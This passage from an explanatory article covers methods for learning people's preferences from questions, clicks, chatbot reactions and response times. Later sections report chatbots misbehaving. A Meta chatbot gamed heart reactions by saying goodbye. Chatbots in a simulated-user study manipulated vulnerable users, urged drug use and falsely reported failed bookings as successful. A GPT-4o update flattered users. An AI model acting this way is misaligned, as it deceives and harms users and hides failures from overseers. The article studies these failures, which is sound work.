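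Christiano and colleagues then compared choosing pairs by disagreement with choosing them at random. They simulated the answers from each task's true score, using 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. They report that choosing by disagreement made performance worse in some tasks, and they suggest using the expected value of information instead. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), choosing by disagreement helped a simulated robot learn some tasks, especially opening a drawer, but made no difference in others.

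Asking questions throughout training had a clearer benefit. When Christiano's team collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model learned only part of the task. In the table-tennis game Pong, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Comparisons of its later behaviour, even randomly chosen ones, could have corrected this.

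Disagreement can be misleading because it ignores how confident the models are. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) writes the disagreement score as p × (1 − p), where p is the share of models that expect people to prefer the first clip. Suppose there are two models, both equally plausible:

| Model 1's chance of the first clip | Model 2's chance of the first clip | Disagreement | Expected information gain |
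|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.53 bits |
| 60% | 40% | 0.25 | 0.03 bits |
| 50% | 50% | None | 0 bits |

*Expected information gain* measures how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about which model is right. It equals the uncertainty about the answer minus the average uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the right model were known. In the top row, one answer usually identifies the better model. In the middle row, either answer is almost as likely under one model as under the other. In the bottom row, the person's answer is completely unpredictable, but it would teach the developer nothing about which model is right.

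Calculating this gain requires a varied set of plausible reward models, and training many separate networks takes a lot of computation. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, instead track uncertainty along a few directions in which the network's parameters can vary. They update this estimate after every answer and draw as many plausible models from it as they need. On simulated control tasks, their method matched the accuracy of four other methods with the same number of comparisons, and sometimes with fewer.

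Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, applied a related idea to a small language model. They estimated uncertainty only in the last layer of the reward model, and used labels from another reward model rather than from people. After 1,400 comparisons, their best version agreed with held-out labels 59.7% of the time, compared with 56.1% when pairs were chosen at random. After 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%. This larger difference may be partly due to chance, because it comes from a single run in which random selection did worse than it had with fewer comparisons. However, all five versions beat random selection at both sizes.

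### Near ties or clear winners

Statisticians studied how to choose informative experiments long before RLHF. A *D-optimal* design chooses questions that make the region of plausible weights as small as possible, and a *G-optimal* design reduces the uncertainty of the least certain prediction. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) connects these methods to reward modelling and compares eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a D-optimal rule to batches of comparisons, so people do not have to wait for the system to update after every answer.

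Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that both designs can waste questions. Suppose the difference in utility between answers A and B is probably between 1 and 5, and the difference between C and D is probably between −0.5 and 0.5. The first range is wider, so a G-optimal design favours asking about A and B, even though A is almost certainly better and the order of C and D is uncertain. Zhao and Jun therefore ask about pairs whose order is still in doubt, which are often near ties. They report that their method needs fewer labels than existing methods on synthetic data and real preference datasets.

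These systems aim to put every pair in the right order. But a reward model used to train a chatbot must also get the size of the difference in reward right, and the order of two almost equal responses matters little. Annotators also contribute least on near ties. If 52% of people prefer C, it takes about 2,400 answers to measure that share to within two percentage points. A system that keeps choosing such pairs will collect many non-attitudes, which are answers from people with no opinion.

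Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, recommend almost the opposite. They generated answers to each prompt with 30 language models and compared several rules for choosing which two answers to label. Another language model labelled the chosen pairs. They used these both to tune a chatbot with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and to train a separate reward model. The table shows how much each score improved over the untrained starting model.

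| Pair chosen for each prompt | Tuned chatbot | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| The pair whose outcome is most uncertain | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be good | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| A likely good answer and a likely bad one | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| A large model's answer and a small model's, with no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

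Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for the chatbot and 0.02 for the reward model as insignificant. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair was worse than random selection for the chatbot and about equal to it for the reward model. The rules that look for large gaps produced a better chatbot with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random selection did with 60,000. The reduction in data was much smaller for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match one trained on the full set without active selection.

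The last row shows that useful training data need not reveal anything new about people's preferences. Nobody judged those pairs, yet they produced the best chatbot and the worst reward model. Large gaps may help DPO mainly by giving it clear examples of good and bad answers. A developer who already knows which answer will win learns little by asking an annotator, even if the pair is useful for training, so developers who want to discover what people disagree about need to ask other questions.

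### When random questions do as well

Other studies have found little or no benefit from choosing pairs actively rather than at random. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) used DPO to tune four language models of up to 7 billion parameters on answers the models generated during training. Their active method picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest differences in estimated reward. It gave no consistent improvement over random pairs, whether the judges were reward models or versions of GPT-5, and each round took about 20 times as long.

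The two teams chose from different sets of answers, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the success of large gaps in ActiveUltraFeedback. ActiveUltraFeedback used answers from 30 models of very different quality, so a good rule could find pairs that random selection would often miss. Oh and colleagues used several answers from a single model, and these probably differed less. They suggest that such answers already suit the model, so random pairs work well. They tested only one active method, so a better rule might still help.

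Their active method did help in one case, when they trained Gemma-2B to avoid harmful answers. Training on random pairs sometimes caused the model's general abilities to collapse. With one judge, random pairs lowered its benchmark scores by 9.6 points on average, with large differences between runs, while the active method left them almost unchanged. The difference between the two methods was much smaller for larger or newer models.

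The extra computing time matters less when people supply the labels. If an expert takes ten minutes to compare two medical answers, a minute of computation that saves one comparison is worthwhile. However, none of the labels in this study, or in those by Cercola and Melikidze, came from people answering the questions that the system chose. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, a 2026 study of hate speech on TikTok, used both human and machine labels and found that none of four selection strategies reliably beat random sampling with either.

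These results are less surprising given how favourable the opening example was. It had one unknown weight, error-free answers and a system that tracked exactly which range remained. A reward model has many unknowns, so most random pairs provide some information about them. Its estimates of its own uncertainty may be wrong, and a system that picks a whole batch at once may choose many pairs that resolve the same uncertainty. Before paying for an adaptive system, a developer could give half of the annotators random pairs and the other half chosen pairs, then compare the two resulting reward models on a separate random sample. The sample must be random because annotators disagree more on near ties, and a test made only of chosen pairs would make them look less reliable than they are.

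### Language models as interviewers

The methods above choose among questions that a designer has already written or comparisons of existing answers. A language model can write a new question in response to what the user has just said. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call this *generative active task elicitation* (GATE) and tested it with 388 people on three tasks:

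- predicting which online articles a participant would want to read;
- predicting when she would think it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread;
- predicting which strings of text she would accept as email addresses.

GPT-4 interviewed participants for five minutes. Depending on the group, it asked open questions, asked yes/no questions or made up examples for them to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. For the article task, two further groups judged existing articles, which the researchers chose at random or to cover a variety of topics. Everyone then answered test questions, and GPT-4 tried to predict their answers from what they had said earlier. The researchers scored GPT-4 by the probability it gave to each participant's actual answer and by how quickly that probability rose during the interview.

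The interviews gave better final predictions than written paragraphs in six of the ten comparisons the researchers counted, and a better score over the whole five minutes in seven. Yes/no questions beat written paragraphs on every task, although the difference was not statistically significant for the moral questions. On the article task, interviews also did significantly better than judging existing articles. The study had only about 20 to 30 people per group, so it could have missed moderate differences between methods. Participants found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so.

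Part of the advantage may arise because people can't fully describe their preferences unprompted. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". People who wrote about their taste in articles rated how well they had covered it at 5.3 out of 7 on average, but at only 3.9 after seeing the test articles. An interviewer can raise cases the user has not thought of, as a decision analyst does, with much less effort for the user.

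Li and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to ask an informative question, without calculating which one would be most informative. In 2024 Kunal Handa and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, combined this approach with Bayesian selection. A language model identified the relevant attributes and worded the questions, while a statistical model chose what to ask. In tests with users, they reported better results than with either method alone. The same year, Chinmaya Andukuri and colleagues trained a model to ask better questions by rewarding those that led to better answers. Judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 72% of tasks, but language models played the users.

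In 2025 Shirley Wu and colleagues trained CollabLLM to consider how each reply would affect the rest of a conversation, which led it to ask more questions about what the user wanted. In a study with 201 people, it raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. These figures measure the whole conversation, so they don't show how much the questions contributed. In December 2025 Anthropic reported on Claude's interviews with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI. The project shows that such interviews can reach many people, but unlike the GATE study, it did not test whether people's answers predicted their later choices.

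### Leading questions and effects of adaptation

A question written during a conversation can suggest its own answer. For example, "Since accuracy matters to you, would you accept a longer wait?" encourages a yes, and a user who mentioned accuracy only once may go along with it. The interviewer's next question then builds on that answer. A fixed questionnaire can also contain leading questions, but a researcher can find them in advance and test other wordings.

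Li and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's interviews influenced people's answers by comparing the test answers of people it had interviewed with those of people who had written a paragraph instead. The share answering yes to each question was similar in both groups. This suggests that the interviews didn't cause large shifts in one direction, but the samples were too small to rule out a shift of 10 percentage points on a single question. Interviews could also have pushed some people towards yes and others towards no without changing the overall share. Participants could look back at their interview during the test, though the researchers told them not to follow it if it conflicted with their intuition.

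Adaptation also gives each person a different order of questions. A user who mentions tennis first may get four questions about sport and none about politics, so her profile contains more about sport even if she cares more about politics. Another user with the same interests may mention politics first and end up with a different profile. Developers who compare the two profiles may mistake the effect of what each user mentioned first for a difference in taste.

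In theory, a Bayesian system can account for how it chose its questions, because each choice depends only on earlier answers, which its estimates already include. This works if the system correctly models how people answer, but fails if earlier questions change later answers in ways the model leaves out. For instance, four questions about sport may make the user more interested in it.

A developer could check for these effects by randomly choosing the topic of the first question and ending every interview with the same short set of questions in random order. If people who started with sport answer the final questions differently from those who started with politics, the interview has influenced them. Repeating an early question in neutral words would also show whether a user still agrees with something she accepted when the interviewer suggested it.

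## Behaviour recorded while people use a product

An interviewer can influence the people she questions, and an annotator may pick an answer only because someone is paying for one. Product logs largely avoid both problems because they record what people did for their own reasons, but those reasons are hard to work out. Search engine developers have worked on this problem for more than twenty years, and much of what is known about learning from behaviour comes from clicks on search results.

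### Clicks on search results

In 2005, Thorsten Joachims and colleagues at Cornell University tracked the eye movements of a few dozen students as they used Google to answer questions. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more often. To test whether this was only because Google had put the better result on top, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students and reversed the order of the first ten for others.

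After the swap, the first result still got more clicks, even when judges considered the second more relevant. When the whole list was reversed, students looked further and clicked lower down. Their clicks therefore depended on position, relevance and the alternatives, because a mediocre result attracts clicks when the results around it are worse.

Joachims and colleagues concluded that a click is poor evidence that a result is good, but reasonable evidence that the user prefers it to the results she skipped. For example, a student who skips the first two results and clicks the third probably prefers the third to both. Preferences inferred this way matched the judges' ratings about 80% of the time. However, a user who clicks the top result hasn't skipped anything, so under this rule her click can never show that the top result is better than those below it.

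### Inverse propensity weighting

A search company can also correct the click counts themselves. *Inverse propensity weighting* divides each click by the probability (the *propensity*) that a user saw the result at all. Suppose 90% of users see the first result and 30% see the second, and 1,000 people run the search:

| | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| Users who see it | 900 | 300 |
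| Clicks | 360 | 180 |
| Weight of each click | 1/0.9 = 1.11 | 1/0.3 = 3.33 |
| Weighted clicks | 400 | 600 |

The first result has twice as many clicks, but only 40% of the people who saw it clicked, compared with 60% for the second. The second result has the higher weighted count, which estimates how many clicks a result would get if all 1,000 users saw it.

Like survey weights, the correction reduces precision somewhat. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the first result and 8 for the second. The answer also depends heavily on the propensities. If 45% of users actually see the second result, its weighted count falls to 400 and the two are tied.

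A company can estimate the propensities by swapping results at random in a small share of searches. If the same page gets three times as many clicks in first place as in second, a click in second place should count three times as much. This ratio also reflects people's trust in whatever comes first, which a record of where they looked would miss. But the ratio may vary between searches, since people look further down when the top results are bad, as the Cornell students did. Weighting also can't correct for pages that the search engine never shows, because they get no clicks to weight.

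Even perfect weights only reveal what people would click. A misleading headline can win clicks from everyone who sees it.

### Engagement and stated wishes

Social media companies rank posts largely by *engagement*, which includes clicks, likes, replies and time spent. In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues tested with 806 Twitter users whether this ranking gives people the posts they want. They collected the top posts from two versions of each person's feed. One was Twitter's own ranking, which favoured posts likely to get engagement, and the other listed the latest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants judged about ten posts from each version.

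Among the political posts, 62% of those Twitter had selected expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Twitter's selection also had more political posts that attacked the other side, 46% compared with 38%. When asked which posts they wanted to see, participants slightly preferred Twitter's selection overall, so engagement gave some information about what they wanted. But they liked its political posts roughly a fifth of a standard deviation less than those in the chronological feed.

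Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the posts by these stated wishes. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it also showed people fewer posts from the other political side, because they preferred posts from their own. As usual with stated wishes, a participant loses nothing by disowning an angry post that she enjoyed reading. In this study, stated wishes and behaviour indicated different preferences about political posts, and deciding which to believe requires an assumption about when people err.

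Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan make one such assumption in a 2022 model. Their user has an impulsive side, which keeps scrolling whenever the next post is tempting, and a reflective side, which weighs the value of a session against other uses of her time. The reflective side decides whether to open the app, but it can end a session only when the next post doesn't tempt the impulsive side.

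A simplified example shows why more use does not always mean more satisfaction. Suppose reading any post takes time that the user values at 1 unit, and a good post is worth 5 units to her. Feed A shows her five good posts and then nothing tempting, so she leaves with a gain of 20. Feed B shows the same five, followed by 15 posts that are worth nothing to her but hard to resist. She reads four times as many posts and gains only 5. A company that compares the two feeds by time spent will choose B.

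She still opens feed B every day, because a gain of 5 is better than nothing, so daily visits don't reveal the problem either. If B added another ten worthless posts, she would lose 5 per session and, if she expected this, delete the app. So engagement can keep rising while satisfaction falls, until the user leaves.

### The case for behaviour

Behaviour has advantages over answers to questions. A popular chatbot has millions of conversations a day, in every language its users speak, and the records keep up with changes in what people ask. Users also face the consequences if they paste a wrong dose or a broken formula into their work. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that trained annotators apply researchers' guidelines, which may not match the priorities of ordinary users.

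Developers can also run an *A/B test*, in which they assign users at random to two versions of a product and compare what they do. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, so a difference in behaviour must come from the versions or from chance. The test doesn't show whether the behaviour means people are better off, which is the problem with feed B.

### How many chatbot users give ratings

Most chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 1–3% of users press them. The figure seems to come from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which took it from a May 2024 blog post by Nebuly, a company that sells software for analysing chatbot use. *How to build your own LLM user feedback loop with Nebuly* (AI Accelerator Institute, 2025), which announces a talk by a Nebuly employee,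 puts the share below 1%. Nebuly has a commercial interest in a low number, so the figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

The share of users who give ratings is also different from the share of messages that are rated. Someone who sends 200 messages and rates one of them counts as a user who gives ratings, but has rated 0.5% of her messages. Han and colleagues report that users of the Meta AI chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. This figure is more reliable because it comes from Meta's own traffic.

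Users who do rate responses may be unusual, since Wang and colleagues report that these users' opinions are often extreme, in either direction. Asking for ratings more often would bring in other people, but Chang and colleagues cite evidence that frequent requests for feedback can make users less satisfied. Search engines used clicks instead, but chatbot users seldom click on links, so developers need other signals.

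### What chatbot users do with an answer

Suppose a user asks who the South African president is because she needs the name for an email. Several things she might do next are informative, but each has more than one explanation:

| What she does | It may mean that | But it may also mean that |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the answer | She is going to use it | She wants to check it elsewhere or show a colleague the mistake |
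| Edits the answer | The parts she changed were wrong or in the wrong style | She added facts the chatbot could not have known |
| Rephrases her question | The answer missed the point | Her first question was unclear, or the answer gave her a better idea |
| Complains or corrects it | The answer failed in the way she describes | She is mistaken, or the chatbot rightly refused a request |
| Stops | She has what she needs | She has given up |

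Edits are especially informative because they supply a comparison between the chatbot's draft and a version the user evidently preferred. In 2024 Ge Gao and colleagues used edits to infer what a user wanted from a writing assistant, then used those inferences to guide later drafts without retraining the language model. However, people throw away drafts that aren't worth fixing, so the worst drafts leave no edits to learn from.

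Unlike a click, a complaint gives a reason. According to Wang and colleagues, a study by Shachar Don-Yehiya and colleagues found feedback of this kind in about 30% of conversations, far more than the share of users who press a button. Liu, Zhang and Choi, in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used two public collections of chat logs to test whether it helps to train on the content of such feedback, for example that the user wanted clarification, and not only on whether it is positive or negative. Training on the content improved answers to short test questions but did little for longer and more complex ones. The feedback's usefulness also depended on how well the user had phrased her first request.

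### Training on complaints

DRIFT is a training method based on the observation that chatbot users complain more than they praise. Wang and colleagues started from 88,920 ChatGPT conversations that GPT-4 had labelled for signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction. About 12% contained dissatisfaction and 5% contained satisfaction.

The method turns each complaint into a training pair. The answer the user complained about becomes the rejected one. The model being trained writes the chosen one after reading the complaint and an instruction to improve, and nobody checks that the new answer is better. The developers then apply DPO and repeat the process with the updated model.

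Before this, the researchers briefly trained the model on 491 conversations in which the user complained and was then satisfied with a second answer. The table shows results for two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model, on two benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers. AlpacaEval 2 also has a version that adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| | Starting model | After the 491 pairs | After two rounds of DRIFT |
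|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench score, 7 billion parameters | 48.7 | 49.1 | 51.7 |
| WildBench score, 14 billion | 55.1 | 54.9 | 58.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, 7 billion | 37.7% | 42.7% | 46.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, 14 billion | 36.7% | 40.3% | 45.3% |
| Adjusted for length, 7 billion | 39.7% | 42.1% | 42.7% |
| Adjusted for length, 14 billion | 43.6% | 45.8% | 44.9% |

DRIFT improved WildBench scores by about 3 points. Its unadjusted gains on AlpacaEval 2 are larger, but adjusting for length removes most of them, and the rest comes mainly from the first 491 pairs.

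It is also unclear how much the users contributed. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by GPT-4, without user complaints. The best WildBench gains were 2.3 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger, compared with 3.0 and 3.3 with real complaints. The method may work mostly because it contrasts a weak answer with a new one. Melikidze and colleagues similarly got their best chatbot from pairs that nobody had judged.

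Training a chatbot on user complaints might teach it to comply with requests it should refuse, since people also complain about justified refusals. Wang and colleagues tested for this and found no increase in toxic answers or successful jailbreaks.

### Training on copying

Copying has the opposite problem, because it provides only positive examples. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that a user may like an answer without copying it, and that this happens more in some tasks than in others. They assume that a user copies an answer only if she likes it and is also in the habit of acting on answers of that kind:

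chance of a copy = chance that she likes the answer × chance that she acts if she likes it

Here are two invented kinds of conversation:

| | Factual question | Casual chat |
|---|---|---|
| Users who like the answer | 60% | 80% |
| Share of those who copy it | 50% | 5% |
| All users who copy it | 30% | 4% |
| Users who liked it, among those who did not copy | 43% | 79% |

People like the chatbot's answers more in casual chat than on factual questions, but a developer who treated every uncopied answer as a bad one would conclude that the chatbot is much worse at casual chat. The last row shows why this conclusion would be wrong. Among 100 people who ask a factual question, 70 don't copy the answer, and 30 of those 70 liked it. In casual chat, not copying an answer lowers the chance that the user liked it only from 80% to 79%, so it is almost no evidence of a bad answer.

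ImplicitRM trains two predictors together, one for liking and one for acting. For each uncopied answer, it uses the current predictors to estimate the chance of each explanation: the user liked it but did nothing, disliked it, or would not have copied it either way. It then retrains both predictors on these estimates and repeats the process.

Wang and colleagues prove that the method gives an unbiased training objective if those estimated chances are correct. That is a large assumption, because the data show only the product of two chances. A copy rate of 30% could be 60% × 50% or 50% × 60%, and a log of copies alone cannot distinguish them. A search engine can move a page from second place to first and measure how clicks change, but a chatbot developer cannot move a casual chat into a setting where people copy things. The developer could instead ask a small random sample of users, in each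 kind of task, whether they liked the answer.

The tests used no real copying. The researchers took three datasets of rated answers, decided at random which well-rated answers would count as copied, and hid the other ratings. They then measured how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model explained:

| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied answer as bad | 12% | 15% | 55% |
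| Inverse propensity weighting | 6% | 15% | 59% |
| Best rival method | 28% | 48% | 75% |
| ImplicitRM | 31% | 52% | 79% |

Inverse propensity weighting helped little here because the version the researchers tested still treated uncopied answers as bad. ImplicitRM's advantage also shrinks as people copy more of the answers they like. On UltraFeedback, its lead over the simplest method was about 65 percentage points when people copied a tenth of those answers and about 10 when they copied nine-tenths. The simulation followed the researchers' own account of why people copy, in which nobody copies an answer they dislike. The method has yet to be tested with real users, who sometimes copy a mistake to complain about it.

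### Accepted and rejected code

Code editors provide a more complete record. When an editor suggests the next few lines, the programmer either accepts them or carries on typing, so a rejection is visible too. In September 2025 the company Cursor described how it uses this to train Tab, its suggestion model, which was handling over 400 million requests a day. In its example, the model earns 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when she rejects it and gets nothing for staying silent. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for making a suggestion is

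0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the highest average reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A reward for acceptances alone would have favoured constant suggestions, because rejections would not be penalised.

Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions. This looks like an improvement, though an acceptance doesn't prove that the code was right, since a programmer may accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later.

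### Hearts in Meta AI

Han and colleagues at Meta tested a reward based on users' heart reactions in a live chatbot. They chose the heart, which they call a Love Reaction, partly because it correlated with continued use. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds. These are correlations, and people who like the chatbot from the start probably both give more hearts and come back more.

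The researchers call hearts implicit feedback, which shows how loosely the term is used. Microsoft's *Encourage explicit feedback on individual system outputs* reserves "explicit" for information that a user gives in order to improve the system. Many people probably send a heart just to be friendly, without meaning to improve the system.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which messages would get a heart, using a million examples. They checked it against ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to attract hearts. The model's average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried it. They then trained three chatbots on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, and gave each to a random group of users:

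| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,100 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts increased by 9.7% and 28%. The 95% interval for the smaller increase is about 1% to 19%. It is probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues assigned users at random but analysed each message as if it were independent, and one enthusiastic user can send many hearts. The larger increase is much less likely to be due to chance.

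People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, as the "bye" column shows. It answered one greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing the user a wonderful day. The version with the highest weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions.

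Treating a heart as proof that a message was good is the same mistake as treating a click on the top search result as proof of relevance, because the heart also depended on the moment in the conversation. A correction like the one search engines use might compare messages only with others at a similar point in a conversation. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high.

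Hearts also come mostly from certain kinds of conversation. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it gave lower scores to justified refusals. Its predictions for the ten earlier versions were accurate, but they did not indicate that the goodbyes would appear.

### Simulated users who could be manipulated

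In 2024, before Meta's report, Marcus Williams and colleagues studied how badly training on user feedback could go wrong. They trained small language models, including an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, to win approval from users simulated by other language models. Some of the chatbots learned to manipulate users. One encouraged a recovering addict to take drugs, and another said that bookings had succeeded when they had failed.

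In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users were open to such manipulation. The chatbot learned to recognise them from what they wrote and manipulated them, while behaving properly with almost everyone else. This would hardly have shown up in an average over all users. Adding safety training or using another model to filter out bad examples sometimes helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

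Simulated users may approve more readily than people do, and the researchers designed situations that rewarded manipulation. The experiments therefore showed that manipulation was possible, but not how common it would be. Less than six months later, OpenAI released a model that was too agreeable with its users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a chatbot that flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday 27 April, the company responded by changing the chatbot's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took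 about a day.

The update changed several things, including the use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift, but it did not claim that the ratings alone would have caused the problem.

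A small calculation shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while each of two new rewards gives them 0.3 and 0.9. The weights of all the rewards sum to 1:

| Weights | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Main reward 0.7, one new reward 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Main reward 0.4, two new rewards 0.3 each | 0.58 | 0.70 |

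Either new reward passes a test when added alone, because the honest answer still scores higher than the flattering one. When both are added, the flattering answer scores higher, so the chatbot learns to flatter. OpenAI has not published the weights it gave its rewards, and some of its changes did not involve rewards, so this example illustrates the mechanism but does not reconstruct the case.

OpenAI's checks before the launch did not stop the update. The standard test results looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the quantitative results instead and later called that the wrong decision.

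The A/B test could not have corrected the reward, because both relied on the same kind of evidence. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, training on those ratings produces a flattering model, and a test that counts the same ratings will favour it. The testers' doubts were useful because they came from a different source.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B results are good. It did not reject the ratings, and noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can fail. Reviewers can at least use a thumbs-down to find conversations worth reading, which doesn't reward the chatbot for avoiding complaints.

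OpenAI had also said in its first announcement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It explained that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback, in a passage reproduced in a 2025 post on its community forum, also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. Measuring long-term satisfaction would probably reveal flattery that people tire of or come to regret. It would miss some cases if the company measured satisfaction by whether users return, since the user in Kleinberg's model goes back to feed B every day.

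## Response times

Software that records a choice can also record how long it took. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Shen Li, Yuyang Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop that shows customers one product at a time to buy or skip. Most customers skip almost everything, so their choices barely distinguish one product from another. But a customer may skip a kettle at once and hesitate for several seconds before skipping a tent, which suggests that she came closer to buying the tent.

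Response times are easy to record and require no extra effort from the person answering. They are harder to interpret, because people also take longer when they have more to read or are distracted, and a quick answer may come from someone who is not paying attention.

### Timing checks in surveys

Survey researchers mostly use timings to find careless respondents. They use the term *speeders* for people who answer too fast to have read the question. In 2014 Chan Zhang and Frederick Conrad set the limit at 300 milliseconds per word, and found that speeders were more likely to give every item in a list the same rating. At that rate, two chatbot answers of 200 words each take two minutes to read, so an annotator who chooses between them after ten seconds has probably not read both. Survey software can also record other paradata (data about how people complete a survey), such as whether a respondent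 switched to another window.

These checks only identify implausibly fast answers. A more ambitious approach uses response time to measure how strongly someone prefers one option, which requires a model linking time to utility.

### The drift-diffusion model

The standard model of this kind is the *drift-diffusion model*, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. In this model, a person comparing A and B gathers evidence over time. The total evidence starts at zero and fluctuates randomly, but on average it drifts at a rate r, which equals A's utility minus B's. She picks A if the total reaches +1 and B if it reaches −1. She decides quickly and almost always the same way when the gap in utility is large, but takes longer and chooses less consistently as it narrows.

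For fluctuations of a standard size, the model gives two formulas:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2r))

mean time = tanh(r) / r

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The mean time is 1 when r is zero. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a utility gap of 2r, so the drift-diffusion model makes the same predictions about choices and also predicts response times.

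Now let Y be +1 when she picks A and −1 when she picks B, and let T be the time she takes. The average of Y is the chance of A minus the chance of B, which equals tanh(r). Dividing it by the mean time removes the tanh:

r = average of Y / average of T

| r | Chance of choosing A | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.9975 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.25 |

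The last two rows, where r is 3 and 4, are easier to tell apart by response times than by choices. In 10,000 choices, B would win about 25 times if r were 3 and about 3 times if r were 4, whereas the mean response times differ by a quarter. By a rough calculation, telling the two cases apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction takes about 3,000 choices without timings, or about 40 response times.

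Some people wait for more evidence before they decide. The model represents this by moving the boundaries to +a and −a, which changes the chance of choosing A to 1 / (1 + exp(−2ar)) and the mean time to a × tanh(ar) / r. Suppose two users each choose A 88% of the time, but one has a strong preference and decides hastily (r = 1, a = 1), while the other has a weak preference and decides carefully (r = 0.5, a = 2). The second user takes four times as long on average. Timings can therefore help determine the unknown unit of utility, provided that the random fluctuations are the same size for both users.

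### Faster choices and stronger preferences

Market researchers have been interested in this link since at least 1979, when Tyzoon Tyebjee proposed response time as a measure of how strongly people prefer a brand. It was unclear whether the link was strong enough to be useful, because many other things also affect response times.

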